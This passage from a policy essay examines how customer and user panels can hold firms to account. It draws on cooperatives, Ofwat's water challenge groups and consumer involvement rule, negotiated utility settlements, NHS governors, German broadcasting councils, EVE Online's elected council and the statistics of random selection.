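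The Co-operative Group sent ballot papers to 2.77 million members in 2013, and about 8.5% of them voted, or roughly 3% of the whole membership. Myners thought this turnout comparable with that of other British consumer cooperatives and the Nationwide building society. In 2012 and 2013, three of the ten regional board seats up for election attracted only one candidate each.

Even when a society's independence is at stake, few of its owners may vote. In 2026 the members of Southern Co-op voted on whether to merge with the Group. The trade magazine Convenience Store reports 16,091 votes at the second of two meetings, from a membership of 300,000, or about 5%.

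The widest count of voter turnout at American electric cooperatives comes from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns for local ownership. *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* used official voting data from 2006 to 2011 and found that more than 70% of cooperatives had turnouts below 10%. Jackson Energy averaged just under 3%, while Kauai's cooperative had 31%, among the highest in the country. Those figures are old, but local ones suggest that low turnout persists. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports turnouts as low as 10% at some cooperatives in Michigan, where the boards set rates and decide reliability standards.

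Free-riding explains some of this, but cooperatives can also make voting harder or less equal. In a law-review article, Smith (2026) criticises cooperatives that give a vote to each meter instead of each member, rely on proxy votes, or obstruct candidates. Some members do not know that they are owners. Lambright-Haynes describes Cleotra Tanner, a civil-rights leader who had lived all his life in a small Mississippi town and knew that his electricity bills were very high, but not that he part-owned the supplier.

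Low turnout may sometimes mean that members are content. WBUR's *Rising electricity costs have led to surging interest in utility board elections* (2026) describes unprecedented turnout at the Salt River Project, an Arizona public utility rather than a cooperative, as bills rose. If members behave the same way, managers may still worry about a vote that most members ignore. But the vote can only protect members against problems they notice, and a rising bill is much easier to notice than a bad property loan.

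Managers of cooperatives can also do well when their members do not. At OurCoop, a British retail society, trading profit halved to £4.3 million in 2025–26. Co-operative News' *OurCoop trading profit halves to £4.3m in hard year* reports that bonuses totalling about £2.7 million were proposed for three executives, including £1.5 million for the chief executive. The society defended its pay policy by citing the risk of losing senior staff.

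### The case for cooperatives

Cooperatives generally survive well. In 2008 Quebec's economic development ministry found that 62% of new cooperatives there were still operating after five years, compared with 35% of new businesses generally. The figure covers cooperatives of every kind, and the people who start them may differ from other founders, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. Ten British building societies gave up mutual status between 1989 and 2000, and none survives as an independent company. But mutual status did not guarantee safety either. In 2011 the regulator told the Co-operative Bank that the Britannia building society would have failed if it had not merged with the bank.

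There is also some evidence that user ownership lowers prices. The economist Robert Feinberg found in *The Competitive Role of Credit Unions in Small Local Financial Services Markets* (2001) that American banks charged less for consumer loans where credit unions, which their depositors own, had a larger share of the market. Even people who had never joined a credit union benefited.

Hansmann's explanation for the success of mutual life insurance shows how ownership can help members who never vote. Someone who bought life insurance in the early nineteenth century had to trust the company to pay her family decades later. An investor-owned insurer could take risks with her premiums and pass any gains to its shareholders. A mutual's managers might still be lazy or overpaid, but they had no separate shareholders pressing them to shortchange the policyholders. A panel cannot reproduce this protection,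 because shareholders still own the firm.

### What panels can borrow

Where users cannot buy the firm, or would gain too little by buying it, a panel can still adopt some of the methods that cooperatives use. This will not give it the power to dismiss managers, but cooperative members rarely use that power. Members also know little about the business, which is a problem a panel can do something about.

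Training can help panellists more than it could have helped the Co-operative Group's directors. One Voice, the Mississippi charity that told Tanner he was an owner, runs free courses on how to vote in electric cooperatives and stand for their boards. Although a course of that length will not teach anyone to run a bank, it could teach a panellist to read a complaints report and to notice when a manager has answered a different question from the one asked.

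Panels should also represent people without directing the firm. The lay directors had to speak for their regions while taking legal responsibility for the whole Group, and Myners found that many put their regions first. Panel members avoid that conflict as long as they are not asked to approve the budget. A firm could still give them a say in choosing the directors who approve it, for instance through two seats on the nominating committee, as Myners proposed for the council.

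Many cooperatives let a set number of members call a meeting even if the board objects. Ordinary members of the Co-operative Group had no such right before the reforms, and could not even attend its general meetings. The water panels in England and Wales can request an emergency session, but this is a weaker power because the company can try to delay the session until the controversy has passed. A panel's rules could instead set how many members are needed to call a meeting and how many days managers have to appear.

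## Setting the panel's mandate and powers

A panel's powers, such as the right to call in managers, depend on its mandate, meaning the rule, contract or law behind the panel. If the firm wrote the mandate, it can usually rewrite it. Before recruiting anyone, a sponsor therefore has to settle what the panel may do and who could take those powers away, and the mandate should cover both. In the water industry in England and Wales, the mandate has changed several times. Ofwat first required every company to have a challenge group, then made the groups optional, and now enforces a different duty under an Act of 2025.

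### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | Case | What the firm can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To comment | Challenge groups at the 2024 water price review | Ignore the comment |
| To receive a reasoned reply | "Your Water, Your Say" public meetings | Explain why it will change nothing |
| To summon executives | Water Voice panels | Send someone who answers badly |
| To negotiate | Scotland's Customer Forum | Refuse, and let the regulator decide |
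| To appoint or remove directors | Governors of NHS foundation trusts | Carry on until enough governors agree to act |

The second power burdens a firm little more than the first. Before the 2024 review, Ofwat and CCW required water companies to hold open meetings where anyone could question them. According to CCW's *Realising the opportunity* (2024), each company then had to tell Ofwat whether it had changed its plans in response to issues from the first meeting, and why. It did not have to act on any of them. But critics can test written reasons, for example by asking for the figures if a company blames the cost.

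A panel's power to summon tends to be weaker in the rule than in the announcement. CCW's *Appendices Water consumer engagement and accountability* (2025) quotes the government's promise that new customer panels would have "the power to summon board members". But Ofwat's draft rule told companies to send a senior executive, who need not sit on the board. In *Our response to Ofwat's consultation on consumer involvement in company decision-making rule*, CCW objected that companies had only to make "all reasonable efforts" to attend, and said that attendance must be mandatory. CCW runs the panels, so it had its own reasons to want full attendance, but it was right that a session without the company is pointless. Sending someone senior is not enough either. CCW's *Consumer panels Expectations of companies* (2025) asks for people who can fully address the panellists' questions, and sometimes that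 will be an engineer.

A panel can negotiate when its agreement would help the firm get something it wants, such as a quick decision from the regulator. The power to appoint directors is stronger, because it affects managers' own careers. But a panel with a strong power may still lack the weaker ones. For example, a panel that can bargain over bills but has no right to see the firm's costs will not know whether it has negotiated a good deal.

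### Challenge groups under a mandate

Every five years Ofwat holds a price review, in which it examines each water company's business plan and limits what the company may charge. Before the 2009 review, CCWater had persuaded companies to discuss their plans with its regional committee and the environmental and drinking-water regulators. For the 2014 review, Ofwat required each company to set up a customer challenge group. Its members were to include consumer representatives, local businesses, councils and charities as well as the regulators, under an independent chair. The group would review how the company consulted its customers, challenge the scale and timing of the company's proposed work, and advise Ofwat on whether customers would accept the plan and the bills.

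CCWater commissioned 61 interviews with chairs, members and company staff in spring 2014. Its *Customer Challenge Group process* (2014) reports that most interviewees thought the groups a success, but that members generally doubted whether the chairs were as independent of the companies as they could have been. The companies replied that the chairs had put "uncomfortable" challenges to them. That is some evidence of independence, though it comes from the companies the chairs were supposed to challenge.

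The usual alternative was a chair from CCWater, but the chair had to stay neutral, so CCWater needed to bring someone else to put its own case. Some of its representatives felt less free to speak up in front of a colleague. Members also complained that Ofwat had mandated the groups with too little guidance on what they were for. Some outside members felt unable to contribute to technical discussions at all.

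### Why Ofwat made the groups optional

Ofwat kept the requirement for the 2019 review and asked for more evidence of independence. Its discussion paper *PR24 and beyond* (2020) set out what had gone wrong. Some groups had argued that companies should be allowed to raise bills as far as customers were willing to pay, even where the companies needed less to cover their costs. Others had commented on cost efficiency and government policy, which were outside their remit. One group had not disclosed what its chair and members were paid.

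Ofwat thought the structure was partly to blame. Each group was attached to one company, which limited how independent of that company it could be. Most companies also forbade their groups to share information about the plans with other groups, so a group could spend years studying one company's proposals without learning whether a neighbouring company offered the same service for less. And because 17 groups were looking for people who understood customer research, some had much less expertise than others.

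Ofwat also found many examples of useful challenges in the groups' reports, and admitted that it might never have seen the most important ones, since a company could have given way years before the final report. Ofwat had some reason to find fault with the groups, because four companies had asked the Competition and Markets Authority to reconsider its price decisions, and some groups had joined companies in arguing that it had disregarded customers' views. But the argument about bills does not depend on Ofwat's word alone, because it is hard to see how paying more than a service costs could be in customers' interests.

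Ofwat considered several remedies, including stricter guidance and regional or national groups. It also proposed running some customer research nationally, so that companies' own surveys would need less checking. It eventually decided to let companies design their own arrangements because they varied in size and circumstances. In 2021 Ofwat referred to "minimum standards" for customer challenge, but by February 2022 these had become "expectations", including that challenge should be independent, continuous, well informed and public. Companies were no longer required to have a group.

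### What happened without the mandate

CCW commissioned the consultancy Indepen to find out how companies responded. CCW's *Influencing Without Power* (2023) reviewed the arrangements while companies were preparing their plans, and *Realising the opportunity* reviewed them after companies had submitted those plans. Together, the reviews drew on more than 60 hours of interviews, 35 questionnaires and dozens of documents. Indepen promised anonymity so that people would speak openly, but this prevents outsiders from checking a story against a named company. The research was qualitative and did not measure the groups' effect on bills or service.

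All but one company chose to have a group for the 2024 review, and the other hired an individual expert. Several had closed their groups after 2019 and started again. Ofwat's supporters could cite this in its favour, along with some of the experiments that followed. One group held half its meetings in public. Another spoke for a "silent majority", because the company worried that a few noisy customers took up too much of its time. Most companies stopped asking their groups to certify the quality of customer research, which had needed specialist skills and produced long reports.

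But a company that kept its group did not have to listen to it. CCW's second review describes one company that set its group's remit to avoid "having to get things through" the group. Another stopped dealing with its group in May 2023, after the group commented on the draft business plan. A third decided not to publish its group's report, although it had published earlier ones. One chair admitted holding back some challenges for fear the company would scrap the group.

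Access to the plans also varied. Of the 16 groups, 11 reviewed a draft business plan, three saw a summary or a selection of proposals, one received the draft for information only, and one did not see it at all. Some companies limited scrutiny by sending documents in pieces or asking for comments at very short notice.

Just over half the chairs nevertheless called their challenge of the plans "very effective", and every company representative in the second round said the group had added value. They were judging their own work or an arrangement they had helped to design. Their specific examples, such as better support for vulnerable customers, are more persuasive, and so is the pattern of answers. Where the chair and the company both thought the group was consistently effective, the company had given it enough members, time and information and let it choose what to examine. This may not show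 that resources cause success, since a company that already intends to listen will also be more willing to pay for advice.

One improvement came without a mandate, after Ofwat said that it would hold company boards accountable for listening to customer challenge. At the first review, only two groups had agreed a formal process for feeding their work into the board's approval of the plan. By the second, 13 of the 16 had. A regulator's expectation can evidently change behaviour when the regulator names who is responsible and will soon judge the result.

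#### Indepen's checklist

The first review ends its summary with a checklist for effective challenge. The company should welcome uncomfortable questions, the group should want to help the company improve, and both should talk honestly about problems as they arise. The group's terms of reference should state a shared objective, the source of the group's authority and how the board will account for its response to the group. The group also needs suitable members, written safeguards for its independence, comparative information, secretarial help and enough time.

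The list is sensible, but no rule can make a company welcome criticism. The second item is also easy to abuse, and Indepen itself warned that companies can steer a "critical friend" towards offering ideas and away from scrutiny. The governance items are easier to write into a mandate, but of 15 terms of reference that Indepen examined in the first review, only two said that the board had authorised the group's work, and only one let the group take a dispute to the board.

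Indepen concluded in 2024 that Ofwat should bring back a limited mandate. Each group would have an independent chair appointed through open recruitment. The board would be accountable for enabling the group's work, and the group would continue between price reviews. The company would publish its annual report with a challenge log and could decide the rest.

The evidence from Ofwat and Indepen is compatible, although one found fault with compulsory groups and the other with optional ones. In both periods, companies paid for their groups and controlled most of their information. The mandate stopped companies from abolishing the groups but left them dependent, and once it was removed, reluctant companies could exploit that dependence further.

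### The consumer involvement rule

Parliament then made consumer involvement a legal duty, but it did not restore the old challenge groups. Under the *Water (Special Measures) Act 2025*, Ofwat must make rules requiring companies to have arrangements for involving consumers in decisions likely to have a "material impact on consumer matters". Ofwat can revise these rules after consulting, but it can't decide to do without them, as it did with the challenge groups. The rules may also require consumers' representatives to sit on a company's board, committee or panel, but Ofwat doesn't have to include this. The UK government's policy statement, *Water (Special Measures) Act* (2025), also describes such seats only as something the rule "could include".

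Ofwat's *Customers to have stronger voice in water companies' decisions* (2025) announced the final rule in November of that year, after two consultations that together drew more than 11,000 responses. It came into force for the established companies on 1 April 2026, and newer, smaller suppliers have until April 2027. A company has to do three things:

- find out what its consumers think and want;
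- feed those views into decisions at the right level of the company;
- ask consumers how past decisions affected them, and use the answers in later ones.

Companies must also consider whether their arrangements are accessible, independent, timely, representative and transparent, and report on them at least once a year. If a company breaks the rule, Ofwat can direct it to take particular steps and can start enforcement action if it does not comply, according to Ofwat's *New rules on water company executives' integrity and consumer involvement*. A panel's complaint does not automatically trigger any of this. CCW has said it will monitor how companies deal with its own panels and pass the results to Ofwat, which at least gives panellists a route to a regulator with legal powers.

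The new mandate replaced the requirement for a body with a requirement for an activity. A company can now meet much of the rule with surveys, interviews and expert advice, without keeping its own challenge group. Companies do not have to maintain groups that do nothing, but a breach is harder to spot. Anyone can see whether a group exists, but it takes a good deal of inside knowledge to tell whether customers' views affected a decision or appeared in the board papers after the directors had made up their minds. CCW therefore asked for an audit trail.

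The first plans were due by 30 June 2026. Thames Water's *Consumer Involvement Rule* (2026) says the company will keep its independent challenge group, which reviewed the plan and had provided 72 hours of challenge over the previous year. Thames describes its approach as "already well aligned" with the rule, although it had finished last in CCW's survey of trust. Its main new task is to work out which decisions have a material impact and to explain how customers influenced them. If other companies also find that they already comply, the rule will have changed their paperwork more than their decisions. The first reports on a full year under the rule will be a better test than the plans. By then, Ofwat may no longer be the enforcer, because the government intends to merge it into a new regulator for England.

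### Negotiating with a regulator in the background

None of these water groups could delay a decision until the company made an offer. Elsewhere, regulators have let customers' representatives bargain directly with a utility. How much the representatives can obtain depends largely on what happens if talks fail.

Suppose a contested hearing would cost each side £1 million, and both sides expect the regulator to cut the company's revenue by £10 million if they cannot agree. The company should be willing to concede up to £11 million, and the customers should accept anything above £9 million. If both sides instead expect the regulator to do nothing, the company has no reason to concede more than the £1 million it would save by avoiding the hearing. A skilled negotiator can get a better deal, but only within the range set by what both sides expect the regulator to do.

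#### Scotland's Customer Forum

Scottish Water is publicly owned, so no private shareholders stood to gain from higher bills. In 2011 the company, its economic regulator and the consumer body Consumer Focus Scotland set up a Customer Forum, chaired by Peter Peacock, a former government minister. The Forum's initial role was to represent customers' priorities. The regulator later asked it to try to agree with the company on the whole business plan for 2015 to 2021, within objectives set by ministers.

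The regulator published notes on what it would consider reasonable, such as how much more efficient the company should become, so the Forum did not have to work out the costs of a national water network by itself. The regulator also indicated that it would probably accept an agreement consistent with its notes, and it remained free to set prices if the two sides did not agree. In early 2014 they reached an agreement under which household charges would rise by 1.6% a year in cash terms for the first three years.

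The economist Stephen Littlechild, a former electricity regulator, studied the negotiation in *The Customer Forum* (2014) and judged it a success. He had long favoured settlements of this kind, and he relied on participants who had helped to create the process. The price is difficult to judge. When the parties agreed to a 1.6% rise, it looked like a cut after inflation, but consumer prices barely rose in 2015, so for a time customers paid more in real terms. No one can say what the regulator would have decided alone. Its notes had narrowed the range beforehand, so the Forum probably had more influence on the plan's contents than on the total bill.

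#### AusNet in Australia

AusNet, which distributes electricity in Victoria, tried a similar arrangement when it prepared its plans for 2021 to 2026. A Customer Forum of five people, led by a former state consumer affairs minister, negotiated with managers over parts of the proposal, including some spending and the treatment of customers. AusNet paid for the Forum. The Australian Energy Regulator advised the Forum but still made the final decision, so it could reject a weak deal or proceed without a deal.

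The talks helped produce a scheme that ties some of AusNet's revenue to customers' satisfaction with how it handles power cuts, new connections and complaints. The talks did not cover the return AusNet could earn on its capital, because the regulator sets that separately. That return is one of the largest influences on network charges, so a change in AusNet's prices over the period is not a fair measure of how well the Forum bargained.

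#### Florida's Office of Public Counsel

Florida's legislature created the Office of Public Counsel in 1974 to represent customers before the state's utility regulator. It is a publicly funded legal office, not a panel, but it shows how customers' representatives negotiate when they can go to court. If a utility refuses to settle, the office can call expert witnesses at a formal hearing and appeal the decision.

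In *Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* (2009), Littlechild found that between 1976 and 2002, settlements involving the state's consumer advocate accounted for about three quarters of the savings customers received from reviews of utilities' earnings, worth nearly $4 billion. Under a 1999 settlement, Florida Power & Light cut its charges by $350 million a year. If its revenue then passed a set threshold, customers would receive two thirds of the excess and shareholders the rest. Utilities agreed to these terms partly in return for benefits such as more freedom in their accounting and a chance to keep some of any extra revenue. A regulator ruling on a dispute may be less able to arrange trades like these.

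The office was not responsible for all of the savings, since falling costs had given the utilities money to return to customers. A right to negotiate also gives an office like this much less influence if the firm can settle with someone else. In 2012 Florida Power & Light settled with large customers, including industrial users and hospitals, over the Public Counsel's objection. The regulator approved the settlement, and Florida's Supreme Court upheld the approval in 2014.

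### Appointing and removing directors

Foundation trusts, which run many of England's public hospitals, give representatives the strongest power on the scale. Each has a council of governors. Patients and local people who sign up as members elect more than half of the governors, staff elect some, and bodies such as local councils appoint others. The governors appoint the chair and the other non-executive directors, and can remove them if three quarters of the council agree. They also approve the appointment of the chief executive. Since 2012 the law has given them an explicit duty to hold the non-executive directors to account, and any merger needs their approval.

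This formally combines a user panel with the main right of an owner. Governors seem to have used the power to appoint much more than the power to remove. In case studies of foundation trusts published in 2012, Pauline Allen, John Wright and colleagues found governors uncertain about their role and with limited influence over major decisions. The power to remove may still have been useful, because a chair who knows the governors could dismiss her may take more trouble to answer them. But dismissal is poorly suited to most complaints. A governor who thinks the hospital is too slow to answer letters is unlikely to try to persuade three quarters of the council to remove the chair. Part-time governors also depend on the hospital for much of their information, as the Co-operative Group's lay directors depended on their managers.

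The government's *10 Year Health Plan for England*, published in July 2025, proposed to drop the requirement for governors and let trusts use other ways of hearing from patients and staff. The requirement is in the National Health Service Act 2006, so trusts must keep their governors unless Parliament changes the law. This protection is the main advantage of putting a mandate in statute, and the water groups lacked it when Ofwat changed its policy. The disadvantage is that a council that no longer does anything useful is just as hard to abolish.

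### The clauses a mandate needs

Most of the failures above happened where a document did not cover the issue. The wording below is a starting point. Indepen proposed the six-month period for draft business plans, and the other periods are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The firm may close the panel only with an outside body's consent, after a year's notice and published reasons. | A chair held back for fear that the company would scrap the group. |
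| Scope | The panel chooses its subjects. The firm lists in advance any that it has no power to change. | A company drew up a remit that kept its proposals away from the group. |
| Information | The firm supplies drafts of major plans six months before it adopts them, with comparative data where available. | Groups saw plans late, in pieces or not at all. |
| Reply | The firm answers each challenge in writing within 30 days, with reasons. | Managers can thank the panel and do nothing. |
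| Attendance | When ten members ask, an executive with authority over the subject attends within 14 days. | "All reasonable efforts" leaves room for an empty chair. |
| Disputes | Either side may take a dispute to the board, which records its decision. | A company stopped dealing with its group after criticism. |
| Publication | The panel publishes its own reports and challenge log. The firm may withhold only personal data and defined trade secrets. | A company refused to publish its group's report. |
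| Enforcement | The panel may complain to a named body that can order the firm to comply. | Challenge groups had nobody to enforce Ofwat's expectations. |

A panel that negotiates also needs a clause specifying what happens if the talks fail and another preventing the firm from avoiding the panel by settling with a friendlier group. If members can appoint directors, the mandate must also specify how many votes they need and how they will get information from sources other than the directors.

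The clauses on closure and enforcement matter most, because a firm that can close the panel or break the rules without consequence can escape all the others. If the firm has a regulator, the regulator can hold the power to close the panel and the power to enforce the rules. A firm without one could sign a contract giving an independent charity or trust the right to sue if the firm withholds documents or closes the panel early. The contract should not let the firm change its terms alone, and it should specify who pays for a lawsuit, since the charity or trust may not be able to afford a lawyer.

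## Choosing the members

A firm that cannot close its panel or withhold documents can still weaken it by filling it with agreeable people. The four main ways to fill a seat are appointment by the firm or a regulator, nomination by an organisation, election by users, and a random draw by the sponsor (sortition).

| Method | What it gives | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Expertise | Members owe their seats to whoever picked them | Quiet members get a second term and awkward ones do not |
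| Nomination | Knowledge of a group's problems | Nobody speaks for people who belong to no organisation | The same associations hold the same seats for decades |
| Election | Members whom users can remove | A small, organised group wins on a low turnout | Most winners come from a few groups |
| Sortition | Resemblance to the population | People who accept differ from people who refuse | Members answer a short questionnaire differently from a survey sample |

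*Who represents me?*, a study of what patients expect of hospital advisory councils, draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who separated several meanings of "representative", including someone whom others have authorised to act for them, someone who shares their characteristics, and someone who serves their interests. Elections provide the first kind and random selection (sortition) the second, but neither method guarantees that members will serve users' interests.

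### Appointment and the patient-majority boards

A firm's managers should not appoint its panel, since they would be choosing who questions them. A regulator is a better choice unless the panel should also examine the regulator's own failings. Some sponsors limit the appointer's discretion by reserving seats for users, as American health centres do.

Federally qualified health centres are clinics that receive federal support and treat patients whether or not they can pay. They serve more than 30 million people, according to *Reviving public provisioning in US health care*. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees them, requires each board to have 9 to 25 members, at least 51% of them patients. The boards govern the clinics, so they have far more power than a panel, but they have the same difficulty finding typical users.

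The boards choose their own new members, and the rules give them wide discretion. Anyone who has visited the clinic once in the past two years counts as a patient, so a lawyer who came in with a bad back would qualify. The patient members as a group must resemble the clinic's patients in race, ethnicity and sex, but HRSA's inspection checklist does not cover their income. Yet *Changes in Performance Measures and Service Volume* reports that 63% of patients had incomes below the federal poverty level in 2021.

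In *Who governs federally qualified health centers?* (2013), health-policy researcher Brad Wright examined how closely patient board members resembled the centers' other patients. He used four years of federal records and judged members' social position by the pay of their occupation. Only a minority of board members were patients who resembled the typical patient, and his interviews with 30 board members confirmed large social and economic gaps. In *Do patients have a voice?* (2013), he found that typical patients who did get a seat were less likely than other members to chair the board or sit on its executive committee. Pay by occupation is a rough measure because it ignores savings and other earners in the household, but that alone seems unlikely to explain both results.

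Wright's data come from the 2000s, but a newer survey by the clinics' trade body suggests why the gap may persist. NACHC's *Health Center Board Practices and Needs Assessment 2023* (2023) drew online responses from 667 board members and chief executives. Of these, 92% said their boards ask existing board or committee members to recommend new members. People tend to recommend people they know, so a board of professionals will probably find more professionals. Among patient members, 57% said they had joined because they had professional expertise to offer. Of all respondents, 45% reported trouble finding patients to serve.

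NACHC's *Health Center Board Composition, Recruitment, and Orientation* (2026) suggests that clinical staff look out for candidates. This would reach patients whom no board member knows, but staff may prefer patients who are easy to deal with. It also includes a sample interview question about whether candidates would be comfortable supporting decisions once the board has made them. That question is reasonable for a board that has to run a clinic, but on a panel it would screen out some of the most useful members.

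It is less clear that a board's resemblance to its patients changes what a clinic does. In *When patients govern*, Wright and Ricketts found that the share of a clinic's patients without insurance predicted how much unpaid care it provided relative to its federal grant, but the share of patients on its board did not. The only exception was a small effect linked to the executive committee. Since almost every centre must have a patient majority, the study mostly compares small majorities with large ones and cannot show what would happen with no patients on the board. Still, it gives a panel some reason to worry more about whether typical users ever set the agenda than about adding one more of them.

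### Nomination and the German broadcasting councils

Germany's public broadcasters answer to councils whose members come largely from organised groups. ZDF, a national broadcaster, has a Television Council that supervises its programmes and elects its director general. Before 2014 the council had 77 seats. Governments filled 19, political parties 12 and religious communities 5. Another 25 went to associations named in law, such as trade unions, employers and charities, and 16 to people from broad areas of society.

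A smaller Administrative Council oversees ZDF's finances. In 2009 its conservative members refused to extend the contract of the chief editor, Nikolaus Brender. Two German states then asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the rules, according to Observacom, an organisation that follows media policy.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* (2014) found that 34 of the 77 members of the Television Council, about 44%, belonged to the state or were close to it. Electing a director general took 47 votes, three fifths of the council, so the other 43 members could not do it alone. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the share on the Administrative Council, about 43%, also allowed a blocking minority. The court limited such members to one third of each council and its committees, so that each has at least two independent members for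 every one with state ties. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he wanted the councils to be largely free of government representatives.

The court decided who was "close to the state" by asking whether a person held political power or competed for it. Ministers, mayors and party delegates counted towards the limit, but judges and university representatives did not. A panel could use a similar test to decide who is close to the firm. The director of a charity that depends on the firm's grants would then count as close, even if she had never worked there.

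It also matters who makes the final decision on a nominee. The heads of the state governments had picked association members from lists of three names and chosen the 16 general members themselves. A list of three lets the chooser take the most sympathetic candidate every time. The court ended the free choice and held that governments may reject an association's nominee only in exceptional cases, for a specific legal reason. A firm that asks charities for three names each should accept the same restriction.

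The court acknowledged weaknesses in nomination by associations. Some interests are hard to organise, so the public interest is more than the combined interests of associations. Seats also tend to go to the largest association in a field, and a law that names the association can keep it there long after society has changed. The court therefore required some way to renew the list, such as regular reviews or letting associations apply for seats.

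According to the judgment, members should act as advocates for the general public, not as delegates of their groups. This is hard to enforce, because a union official who ignores her union may not get its nomination again. The limit on seats for people with state ties does not remove party influence either. Council members had long prepared their votes in informal "circles of friends" with party leanings, and a member with no party office can still join one. But the limit did stop members with state ties from blocking three-fifths majorities on their own. ZDF's Television Council shrank to 60 members in 2016, according to Observacom's *Public Media in Germany*, so at most 20 can have state ties, and the other 40 are enough for a three-fifths majority.

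### Election and the Council of Stellar Management

Players of EVE Online, a space game in which everyone shares one world, elect a panel called the Council of Stellar Management. The council grew out of a scandal in which players accused staff at CCP, the game's Icelandic developer, of helping Band of Brothers, an alliance that The Escapist describes as controlling vast regions of the game. In February 2007 a developer known as t20 admitted in *On Recent Allegations* that he had unlawfully obtained valuable blueprints, but he denied the other charges. CCP then announced that players would elect an oversight committee. Koster, in *Eve democratic?*, quotes a player's sarcastic comment implying that the winners would be stooges of the biggest guilds.

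Turnout in EVE Online's CSM elections was 11.08% in the first and 8.61% in the second, both held in 2008 (Engadget, 2008). Engadget's *EVE Online's fifth CSM election results are in* (2010) reports that turnout fell to 7.36% in the fourth election and then rose to 12.67% in 2010, and that newer players were much less likely to vote. These turnouts are low, but higher than the 3% of the Co-operative Group's members who voted in 2013.

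Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reported that organised voting by alliances had won seats on the CSM, the game's elected player council, for several leading figures in its territorial wars. A year later Alexander Gianturco, who led one of the largest alliances, received 10,058 votes, according to CCP's *CSM 7*. The runner-up had 4,150, and the last of the 14 winners had 1,282. If Gianturco's supporters had split their votes evenly among four candidates, they would have won four seats instead of one.

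CCP later adopted the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a winner's surplus votes pass to the next name on each ballot. A bloc no longer has to plan how to divide its votes, and scattered voters can combine behind a shared second choice. But a small group can still secure a seat when turnout is low. With ten seats to fill, a candidate needs just over one eleventh of the votes to be sure of winning. If one account in eight votes, that is little more than 1% of all accounts.

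Bloc voting can help a panel, because a firm finds it hard to ignore a leader with thousands of organised supporters. In June 2011 EVE Online players protested against expensive cosmetic items, including a virtual monocle that cost more than $60, and against leaked company documents that discussed selling more. PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage* gives the background. CCP flew the council, chaired by Gianturco, to an emergency summit in Reykjavik. Both sides then issued statements that the company did not plan to sell items that gave players an advantage in the game. The council could not have forced this on CCP, and the main pressure was probably that players were cancelling subscriptions. But the company needed someone to settle with, and the council had a mandate from voters.

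By then the council had moved away from checking staff conduct. It had begun by collecting players' complaints and gone on to advise CCP on which features to develop first. CCP Guard (2017), in *A closer look at the CSM 12 election results*, says members take part in continuing discussions with developers about planned changes. Members see those plans under confidentiality agreements, so voters cannot easily judge what their representatives said about the plans.

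In November 2025, players elected ten of the council's 12 members. CCP chose the other two from the candidates who finished 11th to 20th, to add expertise that the council lacked, according to its *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025). Limiting CCP's choice to candidates with some voter support is a sensible safeguard, although CCP could still favor the more agreeable runners-up. The announcement reports 49,870 voters, the second-highest number ever and 40% more than the 35,701 votes that EVE Ref's *CSM 19* lists for the previous council. Every account that voted received a free in-game item, which may attract voters who know little about the candidates.

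### Sortition and the size of the panel

A lottery gives every user the same chance of a seat, so nobody can campaign for one or pack the panel with friends. How closely the members resemble the users then depends on their number, *n*. When opinion divides evenly on a yes-or-no question, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

The margin of sampling error for a panel of 50 is about 14 percentage points. If exactly half of all users favour a change, the panel could easily contain from 18 to 32 supporters. Even a panel of 100, the size of one citizens' council proposed for AI, would have a margin of 10 points.

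A panel chosen at random may include no one from a group that makes up 10% of users. Each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone outside the group, so a 12-seat panel has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of having no one from it. With 50 seats, the chance is about 0.5%.

| Random members | Margin of error | Chance that a 10% group is missing | Chance that a 2% group is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±28 points | 28% | 78% |
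| 50 | ±14 points | 0.5% | 36% |
| 150 | ±8 points | Below 0.1% | 5% |

Having a member on the panel may not be enough for a group to be well represented. If 12 people are chosen at random, a group that makes up 10% of the population has about a two in three chance of getting no more than one member. *Consumer input into health care*, a review of ways to involve patients, warns that one or two consumers on a committee may not reflect the views of consumers in general. A lone member may also find it harder to object.

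To make sure that particular groups are represented, the sponsor can reserve seats for, say, disabled customers or people in rural areas, and draw lots within each group. But these quotas control only the characteristics that the sponsor thought of, and most people refuse the invitation. Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, wrote to 30,000 households. About 1,750 people volunteered, and the organisers drew 110 members from them.

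Suppose that 30% of a firm's users have had a serious problem with it, and that 12% of them accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. Of every 1,000 people invited, 36 with a problem and 28 without one will accept. A panel of 50 drawn from these volunteers will have about 28 members with a serious problem, whereas a perfect cross-section would have 15. A bigger panel will not correct this, and neither will quotas for age and region if the same pattern holds within each group.

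The best remedy is a quota for the attitude or experience that affects who accepts an invitation. Climate Assembly UK set one for how concerned people were about climate change. A firm's panel could reserve seats according to whether people had complained in the past year. The sponsor should also ask new members a few questions from a large survey and compare their answers with the survey's results. It has to do this before the first meeting, before members start to learn about the firm.

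### Lay members or experts

A lay member knows what it is like to wait at home for an engineer who never comes, while an expert is more likely to notice that the firm's average waiting time leaves out cancelled visits. Panels that look for both kinds of knowledge in the same person tend to end up with professionals. NACHC advises a clinic planning a new site to recruit someone with property experience. If that person must also be a patient, the board will choose from the clinic's better-off patients, and the gap Wright measured will grow.

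The opposite mistake is to leave lay members alone with a technical subject. Some outside members of the water industry's challenge groups felt unable to contribute to technical discussions, and a firm may find such a panel easy to reassure. Adding experts helps only if they do not take over the panel, and Wright's finding about who becomes chair suggests that they might. It is safer for lay members to choose the questions and cast all the votes, while experts explain the firm's answers to them. A panel whose whole job is technical should consist of experts and should not be described as representative.

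### Pay and terms of office

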